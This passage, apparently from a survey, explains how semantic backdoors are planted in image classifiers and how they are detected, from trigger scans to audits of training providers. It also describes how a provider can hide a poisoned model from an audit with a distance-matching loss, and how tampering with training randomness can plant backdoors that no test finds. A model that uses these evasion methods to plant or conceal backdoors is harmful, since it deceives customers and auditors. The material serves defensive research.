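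Sun and colleagues tested SODA on 21 networks, 14 of which had a backdoor. The triggers included green cars, cars in front of striped walls, and kangaroos on grass. SODA identified every backdoor, with the correct source and target classes, and raised no false alarms. Each scan took less than three minutes.

This is the best result here for unedited natural triggers, but it includes only seven clean networks, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 35%. At that rate, all seven would still pass about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* compares detectors on pools of models, as the next section describes.

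### Removing a trigger but not the backdoor

A repair that stops the known trigger may leave other ways to activate the backdoor. In March 2026, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, investigated this with four artificial triggers. They first calculated the average direction in which the trigger moves an image's internal representation:

d = average representation with the trigger − average representation without it.

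They then searched for slight changes to each test image that would produce the target label and move the image's representation in the direction d. Each colour value could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255.

On CIFAR-10, the repair method BAN reduced the original triggers' attack success rate to 8–21%, but the new image changes still worked 74–87% of the time. After NAD, another repair method, the original triggers worked 7–10% of the time and the new changes 63–85%. Retraining the network to ignore the new changes did not reliably help, because another search usually found more.

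Some of the new changes may not depend on the backdoor. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a limit of 32 is generous. The main experiments did not run the same attack on a clean network, so they do not show how much of the 63–87% comes from the backdoor. Abad and colleagues also calculated the changes separately for each image, whereas the original attacker could reuse one trigger.

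They did not test natural triggers, but the bandana backdoor suggests a simpler version of the same problem, because hats and headbands also set it off. A defender who repaired the network and tested it only with the original bandana could not be sure that hats no longer activated the backdoor. A better test would also include similar-looking items.

### Checking the answer with another model

Another approach is to check the classifier's answer instead of looking for a trigger. A vision-language model not trained on the poisoned data should label a green car as a car, so its answer would differ from that of a classifier that called it a bird. Xu and colleagues mention running such checks as images arrive as a possible complement to existing defences.

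Comparing a classifier's labels with those of a separate checker does not require knowledge of the trigger, but ordinary mistakes would make a rare backdoor hard to spot. If a classifier is wrong on 8% of clean images, even a perfect checker would disagree with it on 80 in every thousand. A backdoor that fires once in a thousand images would add only one more disagreement. An investigator would need to look for patterns, such as several disagreements with the same wrong label and the same visible object. The checker must also be able to label the images correctly, and a general model cannot tell whether a stranger's face belongs to a particular employee.

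The vision-language model may have a backdoor too. *VISTA* (2026) compares several vision-language models to find visual concepts that make one respond differently from the others, without assuming a fixed trigger or output. It extends a method for text models and probes each concept with several images. A defender could apply the same idea to image classifiers that share a set of labels. The comparison would miss a backdoor that all the models had learned from the same poisoned data, because their answers would agree.

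## Auditing a training provider for a hidden semantic backdoor

A customer who outsources training receives a finished model and cannot see what went into it. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues propose that a consumer protection authority pose as a customer, order a model, and check whether the provider added a backdoor. Because the authority designs the order, it knows the clean training data and the full recipe, including the architecture and training settings.

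### A horse class that includes fruit

Berta and colleagues define a semantic backdoor more narrowly than most of the attacks so far would suggest. The provider adds natural pictures to the clean dataset and gives them all the same label. These pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything the task covers. In one example, the horse class of CIFAR-10 also contains pictures of fruit and vegetables.

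Unlike a green car, a pear has no correct label in CIFAR-10, so the provider can add pears to the horse class with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In this respect, the attack is more like the Southwest plane attack than the green car attack.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers added a superclass (a group of five related classes) from CIFAR-100. Its 2,500 training pictures made up a third of the enlarged class and nearly 5% of the enlarged dataset. For Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they added another ImageNet class. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 90% on both, and clean accuracy matched that of clean networks. Clean networks assigned the attacked label to the backdoor pictures at about the rate expected by chance.

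### Comparing the model with 28 others

The authority cannot simply retrain the model and look for differences, because two honest runs also produce different networks. They start from different random weights, and parallel hardware introduces small numerical differences. The authority therefore has to learn how much honest networks differ:

1. It trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned networks on computers it trusts. Each poisoned network has its own randomly chosen class and set of unrelated pictures, since the authority does not know what the provider might add.
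2. It measures the distance between the provider's model and each clean network.
3. It takes the median of these distances as the model's score.
4. It scores its own 28 networks in the same way and finds the threshold that best separates the clean ones from the poisoned ones.
5. If the provider's model scores above the threshold, the authority concludes that it has a backdoor.

To choose the threshold, the authority maximises Youden's J:

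J = TPR + TNR − 1.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned networks that the test flags as poisoned, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean networks that it passes as clean. Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1, so guessing gives a J of about 0 and a perfect test gives 1.

Suppose a pool has five clean networks scoring 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.19, and five poisoned ones scoring 0.16, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30.

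| Threshold | Poisoned networks caught | Clean networks cleared | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.0 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 0.175 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 |
| 0.200 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.8 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 0.255 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.4 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.4 |

Two thresholds tie at 0.8. The researchers break ties by taking the higher threshold, 0.200, which here means missing a backdoor rather than accusing an honest provider. A model that scores 0.23 would fail the audit, and one that scores 0.18 would pass.

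The researchers classified each of the 28 networks using a threshold set on the other 27. A J of 0.86 means they classified 26 of the 28 correctly, and a J of 0.93 means 27.

### Measuring the distance between two networks

Both networks receive the same pictures, and the authority compares their logits, the raw scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁ and z₂, the distance on one picture is

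1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

This is the cosine distance. It is zero if the two lists of scores are proportional, so it depends on the relative scores a network gives the classes, not on its overall confidence. The invented scores below, for dog, frog and horse, show how much the choice of picture matters.

| Picture | Clean network | Poisoned network | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 1, 7, 0 | 1, 6, 1 | 0.01 |
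| Bowl of fruit | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 6 | 0.46 |

The authority can combine the distances over all the pictures into a single distance between two networks by taking their mean, median, maximum or standard deviation. The standard deviation was the most reliable, perhaps because a backdoor affects some pictures far more than others, though the paper offers no theory.

The authority does not have the backdoor pictures, so it tries to make some from the provider's model. The method, called inversion, looks for pictures that the network confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from that class's real members. It starts with a real picture of class y, such as a horse, whose internal representation is h. It then searches for a new representation ĥ that minimises

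γ × cosine similarity of h and ĥ − probability of class y given ĥ.

The constant γ is 0.1. When this quantity is low, the network still labels ĥ "horse" even though ĥ has little in common with the real horse. A generator network then produces a picture whose representation is close to ĥ and that the model also labels "horse". The authority makes ten pictures per class, and tries again with another starting picture if the model's confidence is below 50%. When the researchers inverted the network that had learned to label fruit as horses, the "horse" pictures looked like fruit.

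### How well the audit works

The authority can also ask the provider for adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause as many errors as possible. ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table compares the audit with existing detectors, including SODA and EX-RAY, which the previous section covered. Where a detector was run on several sets of pictures, the table gives its best result.

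| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Audit with inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.64 | Not reported | Not reported |
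| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not reported | Not reported |
| EX-RAY | Not reported | Not reported | 0.21 | 0.21 |

K-Arm searches for small triggers, but a class with fruit added to it has none. DFTND classified every CIFAR-10 network as clean, and the highest score was 14.22, below the threshold of 100.

Much of the audit's advantage probably comes from comparing a model with clean reference networks, which most of the other detectors don't do. The researchers also ran their procedure with ModelDiff, a method of measuring the distance between two models, using the same reference networks. On standard CIFAR-10 models, this version made only one more mistake than the audit. The researchers chose the logit distance and the standard deviation after trying every combination on four of these pools, which may slightly inflate their results.

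SODA detected every backdoor in Sun and colleagues' own tests, but they designed it for backdoors that relabel some members of an existing class, such as green cars. Fruit has no source class in CIFAR-10 for SODA to identify, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well SODA detects green-car backdoors. The comparison also doesn't show whether the audit would detect them, since relabelling a few cars might barely change the distance between networks.

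With only 28 networks, the difference between a J of 0.86 and a J of 1.00 could be due to chance. Their 95% lower confidence limits are 0.58 and 0.80.

Without adversarial training, other architectures gave similar results. With test images, J on CIFAR-10 was 1.00 for a wide residual network, 1.00 for a vision transformer and 0.86 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Inverted images did much worse than test images on ConvNeXt, with a J of 0.21.

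Backdoors were harder to detect in networks trained to recognise faces. The researchers used 100 people from the VGGFace2 dataset and added a stranger's photographs to one person's class. This is close to a real attack on a door camera, where an accomplice wants the system to recognise him as an employee. The training images gave the best J, 0.71, while test images gave 0.50 and inverted images 0.07. An authority could test which pictures work best on its own pool, but no single choice of pictures worked well everywhere.

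The number of added images could matter more than any of these choices. Every poisoned CIFAR-10 network had a whole superclass added to its training data, and the researchers did not test how J changes with smaller additions. Wang and colleagues used only 784 training images for their airliner backdoor, and a provider who added that few might be much harder to catch.

### Poisoned classes attract other unrelated pictures

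Berta and colleagues also tested the networks on OOD pictures that were not part of the backdoor. Many poisoned networks assigned a large share of these to the attacked class too, so that class behaved almost like a detector for anything outside the task. For example, a network that has learned to classify fruit as horses may also classify furniture as horses.

A likely reason is that the network can separate fruit from the ten real classes with a rule as rough as "unlike all the others".

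Accidental activation would then be more common than the chosen backdoor pictures suggest, because a deployed camera will photograph many things its classifier has no label for.

A tester could use the same effect as a quick check by feeding the model thousands of unrelated photographs and seeing whether it assigns far too many to one class. But clean networks also assign more unrelated pictures to some classes than to others, so the tester would still need clean networks for comparison.

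### A provider who knows the test

The researchers also tested providers who know exactly how the audit works. Such a provider first trains a clean model. It then starts from that model's weights and trains on the poisoned data, minimising the following quantity on clean pictures:

α × classification error + (1 − α) × logit distance from the clean model.

For the backdoor pictures, the training loss is only the classification error, multiplied by α. A small α keeps the poisoned model close to the clean one, which hides the backdoor well but makes it less effective. Some of these models had an attack success rate below 25%, so the researchers left them out of their main analysis. The provider also has to train two models instead of one.

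Inverted images worked best against this attack. The provider can make its model's outputs match a clean model's on horses and frogs, but they must differ on fruit for the backdoor to work. Inversion searches for images on which the two models' outputs differ.

The most realistic test used 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette networks, with 15 of the poisoned ones from providers who tried to hide the backdoor. With 180 reference networks, the audit reached a J of 0.72 using inverted images (43 of 50 correct) and 0.48 using test images. With 28 reference networks, the average J was 0.68 using inverted images and 0.39 using test images. EX-RAY scored 0.08 at best and K-Arm 0.00. An authority should therefore use test images if it expects a careless provider and inverted images if it expects a careful one.

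A provider could also avoid detection by behaving honestly whenever it suspects an audit, so the authority would have to keep its identity and the training task secret. Secrecy also saves money because the authority can reuse its reference networks, which cost about 100 times as much as training one model, until providers learn the task.

### What a failed audit means

An audit with a J of 0.86 would still produce many false accusations if few providers cheat. Suppose it catches 13 of 14 poisoned models and clears 13 of 14 clean ones, and 10 of 1,000 providers add backdoors. The audit would flag about 9 of those 10 providers and 71 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 12% of the flagged providers would be guilty.

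Placing a second order with each flagged provider would help. If the errors were independent, about 9 guilty and 5 honest providers would fail twice, raising the guilty share to 63%. But the errors may not be independent. Berta and colleagues point out that a provider who saves money by training for fewer epochs than agreed could also fail. Such a provider has cheated its customer without planting a backdoor, and would presumably fail every time.

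### When the data or recipe is unknown

The audit does not work for a service that trains on its own private data, because the authority cannot build the reference networks. If the authority had the data but had to guess the training recipe, its clean networks might differ from the provider's for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The researchers did not test this, but the problem with shortened training suggests that false alarms would increase.

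According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the US programme concentrated on finished models because organisations that get models from vendors or public repositories often cannot see how those models were trained.

Some detectors need much less information. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2025) describes a detector that slightly alters unrelated pictures to make the model as confident as possible about them. Confidence rises more in a backdoored model, which tends to mistake such pictures for members of its own classes. The detector correctly classified 79.4% of models when it had no training data and 90.7% when it had a few clean samples. Some of these models came from TrojAI, which has no semantic backdoors, so the figures may not apply to that kind of backdoor.

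In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) order the same model from two independent providers and look for a trigger that makes the two behave differently. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) needs only the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures. But *Lie Detector* searches for a patch and *CLIP-Inspector* for a slight change to the pixels, so neither is designed to find a trigger such as an unedited photograph of fruit.

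### Checking the training instead of the model

A customer who supplies the data can check the training as it happens. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divide the training into short stages and have several cloud providers repeat some of them. Honest providers return similar models, while a provider who is also training in a backdoor returns a different one. When half of the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones.

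Suppose the training has 45 stages and the customer has two other providers each repeat the same nine. This adds 40% to the cost of training and has a 20% chance of catching a provider who poisons a single stage. But a backdoor planted in one stage may fade, and a provider who poisons more stages is easier to catch. The method does not search for a trigger, so it could in principle also find semantic backdoors, but the tests covered only artificial triggers. The method also assumes that the providers do not collude.

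Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, require the trainer to commit to saved copies of the network during training. A verifier later picks k segments at random and reruns them. If the trainer has fabricated a share s of the segments, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 5% of the segments were fabricated, 45 checks would catch at least one of them about 90% of the time. The procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, which is far less than training a pool of 28 networks. However, the tests used only small networks.

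Reproducing a training run exactly may also become practical. *CertiSum* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on both AMD and Nvidia hardware and obtained identical weights. If this extends to complete training runs for image classifiers, an authority that knows the data and recipe could retrain the model and compare its weights with the provider's.

The authority would also have to supply the random numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain simple networks a provider can use the agreed data and algorithm and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the randomness. No efficient test of the finished model can find it. These backdoors respond to slight, calculated changes in the input, so they are not semantic, but they show that knowing the data and algorithm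 is not always enough to rule out a backdoor.

For private data, the closest approach is a signed record of the training. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the provider's system records every update and rechecks a random sample as training proceeds. A verifier can then test, without seeing the details of the training, whether the provider used undeclared data. The method slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter language model by at most 19%. The practical version works only if the provider cannot forge the software that signs the record. The test would expose fruit pictures left out of the declared dataset, but a provider who had declared them as part of a private dataset would pass.
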